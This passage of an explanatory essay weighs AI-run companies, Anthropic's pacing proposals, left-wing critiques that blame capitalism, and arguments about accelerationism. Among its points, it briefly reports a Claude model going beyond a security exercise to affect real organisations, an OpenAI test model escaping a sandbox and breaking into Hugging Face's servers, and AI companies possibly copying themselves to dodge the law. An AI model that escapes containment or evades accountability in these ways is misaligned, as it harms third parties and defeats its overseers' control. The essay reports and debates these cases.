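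Delaware is considering a more direct route. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), its proposed "artificial intelligence company" would let an AI agent sign contracts, own property and be sued through its own legal entity, within a trial supervised by regulators. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October to request documents. The state was still considering the law in mid-November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

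*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the fullest case for such companies. Its example is a man who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the man's network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent was responsible or even how many there were.

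Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so the authorities could always trace it to a human owner. The AI managers would have to guard the certificate, because whoever held it could spend the company's money and computing power. Companies that trusted the wrong agents would go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with stable goals, and to avoid harm for which they would have to pay damages.

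This answers the difficulty with contracts that a fine affects an AI only if it cares about money. A fine would take resources that AI systems need for their other goals, so instrumental convergence, which makes the paperclip maximiser dangerous, would here lead them to obey the law. Fines would work only while the systems had no better way to get resources than staying in business legally.

An A-corp must also have enough to lose for liability to deter it. Suppose one owns $1 million and can make another $500,000 by doing something that has a 10% chance of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million, so it should refrain. But a court can take no more than the $1.5 million it would then own, so its expected loss is only $150,000 and it goes ahead. Compulsory insurance would fix this, because an insurer would charge more than $2 million to cover the risk.

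In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) fears that developers would use AI persons to avoid liability. The maker of a driverless car could say that the car itself should pay the damages, even if it owns nothing to pay them with. He would rather keep people responsible, require them to oversee their systems closely and make sure money is available to pay for any harm. Arbel and colleagues agree that human owners should be liable when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but think this won't be enough once agents act for long periods with little supervision.

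AI managers would be even harder to restrain if they could copy themselves. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports a warning by two researchers that AI-run companies could clone themselves to escape accountability. A human fraudster can also ruin one company and start another, but a court can ban that person from running companies. To ban an AI manager, the court would have to recognise its copies.

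### AI companies that try to slow down

Until AI runs companies, people at AI companies can decide to restrain themselves. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they make AI more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His November essay proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development generally. He opposes a complete pause because he believes that people can build AI safely, and that a pause is infeasible, would let authoritarian states get ahead and would delay great benefits.

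Anthropic has also acted alone, delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests that the legislation set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

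The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock |
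|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research 2 weeks later, nearly all office work 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The six-week delay achieves little in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate, but even twice that would be less than a week. The waiting periods do more because they apply to each new model. They still add far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

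The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 but needs to stop. Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to leave time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

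These estimates all come from one model of events that have never happened, so the exact number of days means little. Their small size is easier to believe, because a company in a race can't safely delay by more than its lead. Anthropic's managers gave up six weeks, which a paperclip maximiser would not have done, but the gaps in that race are a few months. The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would also apply to Anthropic's American rivals, so none of them would lose ground to another by waiting. Chinese developers would not have to wait, and Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of theirs.

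## Whether blaming capitalism weakens the case for AI risk

A company that can slow down only as much as its lead over its rivals allows seems to be a victim of competition as well as a source of danger. Many writers on the left conclude that the problem is capitalism, an economy in which privately owned companies compete for profit. Some add that capitalism also explains why people fear AI.

### The strawberry machine

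The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case for this in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries, which covers the Earth in strawberry fields and wipes out humanity as a side effect. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang suggests that technologists find it plausible because they are used to companies that behave the same way, growing as fast as they can and destroying competitors until they have a monopoly. He argues that superintelligence is such a vague idea that Silicon Valley could equally have pictured a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems nobody else can follow, but it pictured "no-holds-barred capitalism" instead.

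Chiang also finds it odd that a machine cleverer than any human should lack "insight", his word for the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He says corporations lack it too, because under capitalism the people who run them are expected to replace their own judgement with the market's. This example weakens his argument, because if companies are very good at getting what they want and have no insight, then insight does not come automatically with competence, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. He could answer that companies aren't superintelligent, but then they are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would be like.

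He rejects the theory that tech giants spread fear of AI to distract people from the sale of their data, since Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained most from a distraction, was relaxed about AI. He thinks the fears are "probably genuine" but unfounded, and that they reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. The essay ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it.

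Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex in 2018 that a resemblance between two things is not evidence against either. Fusion power stations would resemble stars because the same process drives both, but nobody infers that fusion power is impossible. He also distrusts the charge of *projection*, which means attributing one's own faults to others. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she secretly hates them, and are amazed when the husband turns out to be abusing them. Such explanations are easy to invent. For example, one could claim that Einstein imagined black holes because astrophysicists swallow the humanities' funding.

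Alexander also objects that the modern theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines is older still. This history refutes the claim that start-up culture produced the fear, but not the weaker claim that it made the fear popular. A billionaire addressing America's state governors gets more attention than a philosopher in Oxford, and Chiang's essay begins with how visible the warnings had become.

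Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, one called komponisto wrote that Chiang was calling capitalism dangerous for the reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous, which is no argument that AI is safe. That is right about Chiang's main subject, but Chiang also denied that the fears about AI reflect a real threat, and wrote that we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind. Alexander was answering a claim Chiang had made, even if Chiang cared more about capitalism.

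### Four claims

People who blame capitalism may mean any of four things, and only one of them would make AI safe.

| Claim | Could AI itself still be dangerous? | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism is the danger instead of AI | No, only what its owners do with it | Whether AI harms people when nobody is seeking a profit |
| Fear of AI is projection | Yes | Who had the fear first, and whether people outside business share it |
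| Both dangers share a cause | Yes | Whether AI trained on a narrow objective sacrifices what the objective omits |
| Capitalism makes AI more dangerous | Yes | Whether developers under more commercial pressure take more risks |

Chiang has blamed capitalism instead of AI, but he has also described a way capitalism could make AI more dangerous. NAB Amplify quotes a 2023 essay in which he says the doomsday scenario is "AI-supercharged corporations" destroying the environment and the working class, not a machine that makes paperclips. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes another passage, in which he predicts that most companies will prefer an AI that puts shareholder value above everything to one that has principles. He can hold both views only if an AI is never more dangerous than its owner wants it to be.

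The analogy counts against the claim that the danger is capitalism rather than AI. If companies poison rivers because they pursue a number that doesn't include the damage to rivers, a machine that pursued such a number would be dangerous for the same reason, whoever owned it. One incident provides a little direct evidence. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and affected real organisations. A company had built the model, so the case doesn't entirely rule out capitalism as a cause, but nobody stood to profit from what the model did.

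A charge of projection can weaken testimony. Suppose you think an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and then learn that a well-informed billionaire is worried. If there is an 80% chance that he would worry if the danger were real, and a 20% chance if it were not, you should raise your estimate to 31%. If you then find that the chance is 80% in either case, because he sees his own ruthlessness everywhere, you should return to 10%, not drop to zero. Turner's theorems and the experiments on language models are still as strong evidence as they were before. The likeness between a start-up and the strawberry machine doesn't show that anyone is projecting, since we would see the same likeness if both really did neglect whatever their goals left out.

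The analogy best supports that shared cause, as a hypothesis to test on AI systems. The claim that capitalism makes AI more dangerous hardly needs an analogy, because OpenAI and Anthropic are companies and what we know about companies under pressure applies to them directly.

### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

The argument resumed in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour called such warnings *criti-hype*. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". On this view, a technology that could destroy humanity sounds worth a great deal of investment, and talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Seymour accepts that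 Coxon is sincere, but thinks the fear also gives people a reason to build the technology, because conscientious developers feel they must build it before unscrupulous ones do.

This puts Seymour close to the view that the danger is capitalism rather than AI. He supports it by arguing that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers may call some regularity in its output a goal because that description predicts well, he says, but they then treat the goal as a real cause that can generate other goals, such as self-preservation.

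Something like this does happen in machines without any inner life. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. Nobody told it that queens were valuable, yet it protects its queen, because throwing the queen away usually loses the game. An opponent who ignores this will play badly, even if "protects" is only a description. We need experiments to find out whether language models come to protect themselves in a similar way, since comparing them to thermostats doesn't answer the question.

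Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, also in Jacobin, replied to a blunter post by Seymour on social media. Phillips admits that earlier alarms, such as the one about nanotechnology turning the world into "grey goo", came to nothing, but argues that the boy who cried wolf lived in a place that had wolves, and that his false alarms made people slower to react to a real one. Self-interest can't explain all the concern about AI, because many of those sounding the alarm have no product to sell. One is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system, though Phillips recognises that a threat to banks is a long way from extinction. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the worries go back decades, although company bosses may sometimes exaggerate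 them to promote their products.

If the warnings are advertising, the industry has persuaded a senator to try to outlaw its main ambition. In July The Nation (2026) complained that Senator Bernie Sanders was responding to stories the industry tells to make its products seem more capable. Phillips reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

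Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, objects that talk of AI "going rogue" shifts blame from companies to machines. In July an OpenAI test model escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what it could do, and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Ahmadzai argues that people chose the protocols and the pace of work. This is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but not to doubt that the model could find its own way out. A company that knows its product may do that bears more responsibility. Calling AI an agent may not even protect developers from blame, as the experiment on the AI-made portrait suggested.

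Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, doesn't believe that AI will exterminate humanity either, but thinks the idea may help the movement against Big Tech. So the same fear might help companies raise money and their opponents recruit, and we can learn very little about whether a belief is true from who benefits from it.

### Profit as a reason to hurry

The sociologist Nick Couldry accepts the warnings in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He discusses a September essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that the company was losing its ability to check models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki wanted to pace, rather than stop, the work on AI that improves itself, which he called "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry sees this reasoning as a symptom of capitalism. He thinks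 powerful computing will inevitably be profoundly misaligned with human life when it serves almost nothing except profit, national economic competition and efficiency.

Pachocki's remark is good evidence that competition can keep a company moving ahead even when its own chief scientist sees grounds for caution. But "inevitable" is too strong, because Couldry himself reports that three weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to release. He predicts less restraint when more is at stake, for instance just before Anthropic goes public at a possible value of $2 trillion, and we may be able to check this. A theory that counts rivalry between nations as part of capitalism is harder to test, and such rivalry also occurs without shareholders, as when the Soviet Union raced the United States to build missiles.

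Commercial pressure can also do harm when the technology works perfectly. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, imagines an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. Market incentives determine whether the practice lets the doctor spend longer with each patient or gives that doctor five times as many patients and fires the other four doctors. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick similarly fears that AI could corrode democracy without malfunctioning, by concentrating capital further.

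Technology and capitalism are harder to separate as causes when a model misbehaves. The essay on Schneier's site lists flattery by chatbots as a technological problem, but attributes it to developers' choice to train models that please users. Both explanations seem right. Training a model on people's approval tends to produce flattery, and a company whose customers enjoy flattery has little reason to remove it. Customers do complain about invented facts, and the essay says the big developers have worked hard on such errors.

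The best test of whether the profit motive makes AI more dangerous would be to compare private and public developers. The same essay gives the example of Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on properly licensed data, using public computers and hydropower. This example suggests that a public developer can treat authors and the climate better. But Apertus was much weaker than the leading commercial models when it came out, so it can't show how careful a public laboratory would be with a dangerous model.

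Dave Rollo accepts even the gravest warnings about AI. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, he calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". He uses "growth mania" to mean the pursuit of economic growth for its own sake, and argues that it explains why companies are in such a hurry to develop AI. Rollo works for an organisation that campaigns for a steady-state economy, and sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which passed a resolution for a moratorium on human-level AI.

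But Rollo expects a superintelligence to be dangerous for a different reason. Humans pushed other species aside because they were more intelligent, and a more intelligent AI could do the same to us. Humans and their livestock now make up 95% of the weight of all mammals. This displacement has little to do with growth mania, which Rollo dates from the middle of the twentieth century. By about 1500, people without a stock market or a measure of GDP had hunted the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, to extinction. If Rollo is right about intelligence, an economy that didn't grow would give us more time before a superintelligence arrived, but wouldn't make the superintelligence any safer.

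### Teaching an economy to stop

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) turn these complaints into a programme. They belong to the post-growth school, whose members think rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They argue that people who build advanced AI in an economy aimed at endless growth "would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth".

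That step needs more argument than they give it. Developers train models to predict text, satisfy human raters and complete tasks, and don't score them on GDP. A company that wants to grow for ever can still make an accurate thermometer. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that customers who want growth will give AI agents goals such as increasing a bank balance, as in the vending-machine tests, and will buy the agents that do best at them.

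Readers can judge the proposals separately from the theory behind them. The last column below indicates whether each proposal would still reduce the danger if AI were just as hard to control in an economy without profit.

| Proposal | Intended effect | Useful even without a profit motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | AI meets several thresholds and maximises nothing | Yes, if training can make a model stop |
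| Caps on energy or computing power | Data centres can't expand without limit | Yes |
| Non-profit or cooperative ownership | Developers no longer answer to investors | Not much |
| An international laboratory like CERN | Countries develop AI together | Yes, if the main rivals join |
| Tools before agents | AI explains and advises, and people act | Yes |

*Satisficing* here means meeting several needs at once without pushing any of them to an extreme. Meeting one need can't make up for a lack of another. O'Neill and colleagues say an AI with this task is harder to imagine as a paperclip maximiser than one told to raise GDP. This aim is sensible, but naming the thresholds doesn't guarantee a model will respect them, as GPT-4o mini's overshooting in the homeostasis experiment showed.

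Caps are the most robust idea on the list. The post-growth researchers want them because of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more. Suppose electricity is the only cost of running a model, and a new chip halves the amount needed. If people respond by using the model 2.8 times as much, total electricity use rises by 40%. If they use it only 1.5 times as much, the total falls by 25%. A cap would limit the total in either case. A limit on computing power would also restrict the largest training runs, whatever the developer's motives.

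O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that very capable AI might overcome an old objection to planned economies, that no planner could do all the necessary calculations. This would give an AI far more control than any company gives one today, and the planners would have to solve the alignment problem first.

### Whaling by the tonne

Defenders of markets reply that other systems reward proxies too. Conrad Honcho, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, wrote that every economic system has perverse incentives, and that the problem is almost certainly worse where the state uses more force. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *social media feeds misaligned when viewed through ai safety* makes the narrower point that capitalism's resemblance to a misaligned optimiser doesn't imply that any alternative would be better aligned.

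Soviet whaling is a well-documented example. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham studied it using internal reports and interviews with former whalers. State planners set annual targets by weight, and crews earned bonuses only if they met them. Rotten carcasses counted as much toward the target as sound ones. The planners often raised the target to match the previous year's catch, so a fleet that beat its target by 10% every year would have to double its catch in a little over seven years.

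The Soviet Union had agreed to international limits on whaling, but it falsified its catch reports, leaving out about 180,000 whales from 1948 onward. In the southern hemisphere its fleets killed more than 48,000 humpbacks but declared only 2,710. Officials largely ignored their own scientists' warnings, as DuPont's executives had. Whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand that hunted the same humpbacks closed in the early 1960s, when the population collapsed.

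The Soviet example doesn't show that planning is worse than markets, since whaling companies from Norway, Britain and elsewhere had already depleted one species after another. But the Soviet fleets had no shareholders, and they did the same kind of damage because they were rewarded for raising their output. A state laboratory ordered to beat a foreign rival at AI could face much the same incentives.

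It could also be harder to stop than a company. Lawyers for DuPont's neighbours obtained the company's emails through the courts. Nobody could sue the Soviet fisheries ministry, and the true scale of the catches began to become public only in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

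## The analogies as arguments against accelerationism

Some strong supporters of capitalism agree with its critics that it resembles an artificial intelligence. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, said on Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold in 2026 that he thinks capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. Chiang made a similar comparison to argue for restraint, but Verdon wants the algorithm to run faster. Verdon's critics respond with analogies to tumours and paperclip maximisers.

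### What accelerationists want to speed up

Nick Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other without limit. He writes that it "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". Since the 1990s Land has described capital as an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human societies, and he doesn't claim that this will be good for people. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of his philosophy, accepts that he follows real tendencies of capitalism but argues that his contradictions are a reason to doubt that capital is breaking away from human minds.

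In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Verdon and a co-author known as bayeslord argue from physics that the universe favours matter that captures useful energy and uses it to maintain and copy itself. They see life, intelligence, companies and finally capitalism as products of this tendency. They say e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that capture ever more energy, and that it has no particular loyalty to biological life.

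Land's "techno-capital machine" uses people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) borrows the phrase but says the machine "works for us". He credits technology with ending darkness, cold and much starvation, and believes that "everything good is downstream of growth".

| | What grows | Why that is good | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Capital | He doesn't say it is good for anyone | They host it for a while |
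| Verdon and bayeslord | Intelligence and the energy it captures | It follows a tendency in physics | They are one form of intelligence, and others may succeed them |
| Andreessen | Technology and markets | People become richer, healthier and freer | They are the ones who benefit |

Someone can value growth as an end, good even when nobody gains from it, or as a means to things such as food and medicine. We can tell which view they hold by asking whether they would still welcome growth without its benefits. Suppose a country's output rises by 5% because an earthquake has destroyed half its houses and builders are working overtime to replace them. Anyone who values growth as a means would not welcome this increase. Andreessen would presumably agree, since most of his manifesto is about what growth does for people, but he also writes that "growth is progress", as if there could never be one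 without the other. Verdon goes further and proposes measuring progress by the amount of energy captured.

### A tumour grows too

A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* (2024) responded to a phrase about "entities that are most inclined towards growth" by commenting that the word for such an entity is "cancer". The underlying argument is that expansion is not enough to make a process good, since tumours and paperclip maximisers expand too and hardly anyone thinks they are good.

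This argument is more secure than most arguments based on these comparisons, because it doesn't require the economy to resemble a tumour in any other respect. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. It also doesn't matter that nobody has built a paperclip maximiser, since the question is whether its growth would be good. But the argument proves less than people sometimes want, because it shows that growth needs some further justification and leaves open whether real economic growth has one.

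A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* asks the reader to imagine that their mother has cancer. Her doctor could treat her but declines, because it is the "will of the universe" that she die and return her nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to younger living things. The doctor spends the rest of the visit explaining the chemistry.

The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but the fact that nature tends to do something is not a reason to help it along. The story doesn't quite work as an objection to e/acc, though. Verdon wants life and intelligence to expand and doesn't recommend accepting whatever happens, so an accelerationist doctor would try every drug available. Verdon could add that a tumour fails by his own standard, because he wants civilisation to last as long as possible and a tumour usually dies with its host.

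That reply deals with most tumours. It doesn't deal with a contagious cancer that has been passing from dog to dog for thousands of years, or with a paperclip maximiser, which could last as long as it had matter to use. Verdon's preferred measure of progress makes the difficulty worse. He points to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses *P* watts scores

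*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10.

| Civilisation | Power used (watts) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | About 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Humanity with the same comforts but 20% less energy, thanks to better insulation | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 0.72 |
| A paperclip maximiser that uses half the Sun's output, with no people left | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.03 |

Verdon also suggests multiplying a civilisation's power by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and calls the product, its total intelligence, the ultimate good. This measure would at least reward efficiency, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, a paperclip maximiser could also score very highly on it.

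He likes these measures because physicists can define them, whereas he says suffering is not an objective quantity. He regards pain as a noisy signal that one's survival is at risk. A kidney stone is agonising but rarely fatal, so on this account most of the pain is noise, even though the patient still suffers. Physicists can measure how much energy a civilisation uses, but deciding that energy use is what matters is still a value judgement.

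*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also defends accelerationism by arguing that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligences that feel nothing, because conscious ones will outcompete them. If this were true, a universe full of growth would at least contain somebody to enjoy it. But Verdon and bayeslord offer no evidence for the claim, and the best chess programs beat every human without any sign of being conscious.

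The argument has least force against Land, who has already called humanity a temporary host and sees no inconsistency to fix. Scott Alexander answers him differently in the essay on Moloch. Land's circle used the name Gnon, from "nature or nature's God", for the forces that reward some societies and destroy others, and some members advised conforming to those forces. Alexander replies that Gnon is just another name for Moloch and that obeying it won't save anyone. He argues that competition would discard art, love, philosophy and eventually consciousness if they slowed a competitor down. He borrows Bostrom's image of a Disneyland with no children, an enormously productive economy with nobody left to benefit. Alexander accepts much of Land's forecast but treats it as a reason to resist. They disagree about what is worth having, and more facts about capitalism would not settle that disagreement.

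### Three hours of argument

Connor Leahy argued against growth in a debate with Verdon that a podcast released in February 2024. According to the chapter list in MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), they discussed leaded petrol, dangerous aliens, the difference between growth and value, and whether to publish the designs of the F-16 fighter.

Leahy asked whether supporters of e/acc should want to collapse the false vacuum. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, it is a false vacuum, and some event could tip a small region into a lower state. The change would spread at almost the speed of light, releasing energy and destroying everything in its path. Someone who valued only the release of energy ought to be in favour of this.

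*My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a LessWrong post, objects that this method can discredit any goal. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to stop AI progress should welcome human extinction, because that would stop it. A commenter replies that stopping AI is only a means for Leahy, whereas Verdon had presented growth as the standard of goodness itself. The commenter is right that this matters. People can drop a means when it no longer serves their purpose, so it is unfair to push it to an extreme. But if growth is someone's only final value, they have no other value that could give them a reason to stop.

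Mowshowitz notes that Verdon briefly admitted during the debate that energy and growth were not his only final values. He thereby gave up the claim that the counterexamples refute, which left a disagreement about how dangerous powerful technology is and how much danger is acceptable.

Leahy's main argument on this was that the world is "non-ergodic", meaning that a good average result is no use to someone who gets wiped out along the way. Suppose a gambler stakes everything, 20 times in a row, on a bet with a 90% chance of tripling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. On average the money grows more than 400 million-fold, but the gambler has an 88% chance of ending up with nothing. Verdon has compared civilisation to an investor whose wealth compounds because he takes calculated risks. But an investor can keep some money back, which a civilisation on one planet can't easily do.

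This argument for going slowly is weaker than it first appears. If each powerful new technology has the same fixed chance of killing everyone, developing ten of them in a century is as dangerous as developing ten in a decade. Delay reduces the danger only if people use the time to make each technology safer. Speed also has some safety benefits. Verdon points out that an advanced civilisation could deflect an asteroid. But asteroids big enough to cause a mass extinction hit the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century, and a delay of a few decades would add very little risk.

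The LessWrong post's author thinks AI will improve gradually, leaving plenty of time to stop when necessary. The debate should be about whether that is true, and comparing AI to tumours doesn't help answer it. By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that it was time to slow down.

### What the physics shows

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* relies on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies matter that receives a steady supply of energy from outside. England built on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. If a process releases heat into surroundings at a constant temperature, then

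(chance of the process)/(chance of its exact reverse) = e^*σ*,

where *σ* is the entropy that the process adds to the surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Entropy is roughly a measure of how thoroughly energy has spread out and become useless. A billiard ball that rolls to a halt turns about a joule of motion into heat, which at room temperature makes *σ* about 2.4 × 10²⁰. The chance that the same heat will gather itself together and set the ball rolling again is, for all practical purposes, zero.

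England extended this result to compare how likely two outcomes are, such as a dish of chemicals turning into a colony of algae or staying a soup. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* goes through the derivation and finds it sound. It identifies four factors that affect which outcome is more likely: how close each outcome is to equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, how much energy is dissipated (turned into waste heat) on the way, and how much that amount varies from one path to another. All else being equal, the outcome that dissipates more energy is more likely.

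All else is rarely equal. The essay gives the example of a lone tree on a sealed plot of land that receives sunlight but no new matter. The sunlight ends up as heat whether or not it passes through a leaf first, so the tree gains no advantage from dissipating it and eventually dies and rots. Similarly, Mercury receives and re-emits roughly as much solar energy as the Earth, because it is smaller but much closer to the Sun, yet nothing lives there. Scientists still have to study a planet's chemistry to find out whether it will produce life, as they would without the theory.

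The theory also requires an outside supply of energy. The Earth has the Sun, but nobody knows of anything that supplies the universe as a whole, so the theory can't describe a "will of the universe". If the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes far more than people. By the essay's calculation, throwing nutrients into any realistic black hole creates more entropy than letting bacteria grow on them. Verdon can reply that he wants civilisation to put energy to good use and doesn't care about entropy for its own sake, but then a tendency towards dissipation doesn't support what he wants.

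Even if a theory of this kind were correct, it would not create a duty. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, but parents had no duty to accept that. A real law of nature, such as gravity, also holds whether or not anyone supports it. If people can slow AI down, the decision is theirs and is not settled by physics. Verdon told Manifold that nobody can stop progress, but also that people can avoid causing unnecessary suffering on the way. To do that, they have to judge the ways forward by something other than growth.

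*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also appeals to biology. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is, roughly, that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to its variance in fitness, so a more varied population adapts faster. In the hypothetical industry where 10% of firms cut corners and grow by 7% a year while the others grow by 5%, the average growth rate is 5.2%. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02², or 0.000036, so selection at first raises the average by about 0.0036 percentage points a year. This is a rise in fitness in Fisher's sense, and it happens because the firms that cut corners make up a growing share of the industry.

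Hsu suggested to Verdon that worried people would welcome as much variety as possible if the chance of a disaster stayed very low. Verdon answered that nobody can cut off the worst outcomes without losing the best ones. But drug companies routinely do something close to that when they give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers before selling it to millions. Evolution also depends on its failures being local. If a fungus destroys one variety of wheat, farmers can plant another, but an experiment that kills everyone leaves nothing to select from.

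### Whether growth has paid off

The analogies don't refute the case for growth as a means, and its defenders can cite a strong record. Around 1820 roughly four-fifths of the world's people lived in extreme poverty, and now about a tenth do. Average life expectancy has risen from a little over 30 years in 1900 to more than 70. Comparing growth to a tumour doesn't answer this evidence, because a tumour doesn't lengthen its host's life.

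However, the figures don't support every kind of growth. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the gain came from measures such as vaccines, insecticides and better sanitation, which even poor countries could adopt. Andreessen can fairly claim these as technology, but governments often paid for them and sometimes made them compulsory. Governments also made companies remove the lead they had added to petrol.

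Andreessen's most precise argument relies on a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Andreessen rounds the figure to 2% and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Nordhaus measured how producers and customers divide the gains, without subtracting harm to anyone else. That kind of calculation leaves out DuPont's neighbours, who drank PFOA whether or not they owned a Teflon pan. DuPont earned about $1.1 billion from using PFOA, in 1984 values. If that was 2% of the total value, Teflon was worth $55 billion to society, nearly 150 times the estimated $369 million cost to the neighbours' health. Even if the true health cost was several times higher, banning Teflon would have cost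 society more than it saved. But DuPont could have made Teflon without polluting the water, by burning the waste cheaply. The 2% figure is therefore a good argument against stopping innovation, but not against making it safer.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about the debate offers a simpler defence, which is that technology has done more good than harm since the industrial revolution and no invention has yet destroyed civilisation. The commenter adds that miners, unlike mine owners, got little benefit from coal until governments stepped in. The record of survival is also less reassuring than it sounds. If people had developed 300 major technologies, each with a 0.5% chance of destroying civilisation, they would have had a 22% chance of surviving them all, so our survival so far would not be very surprising. Another hundred such technologies would still carry a 39% chance of disaster.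 People can also only ever observe a record of survival, because otherwise nobody would be left to observe it.

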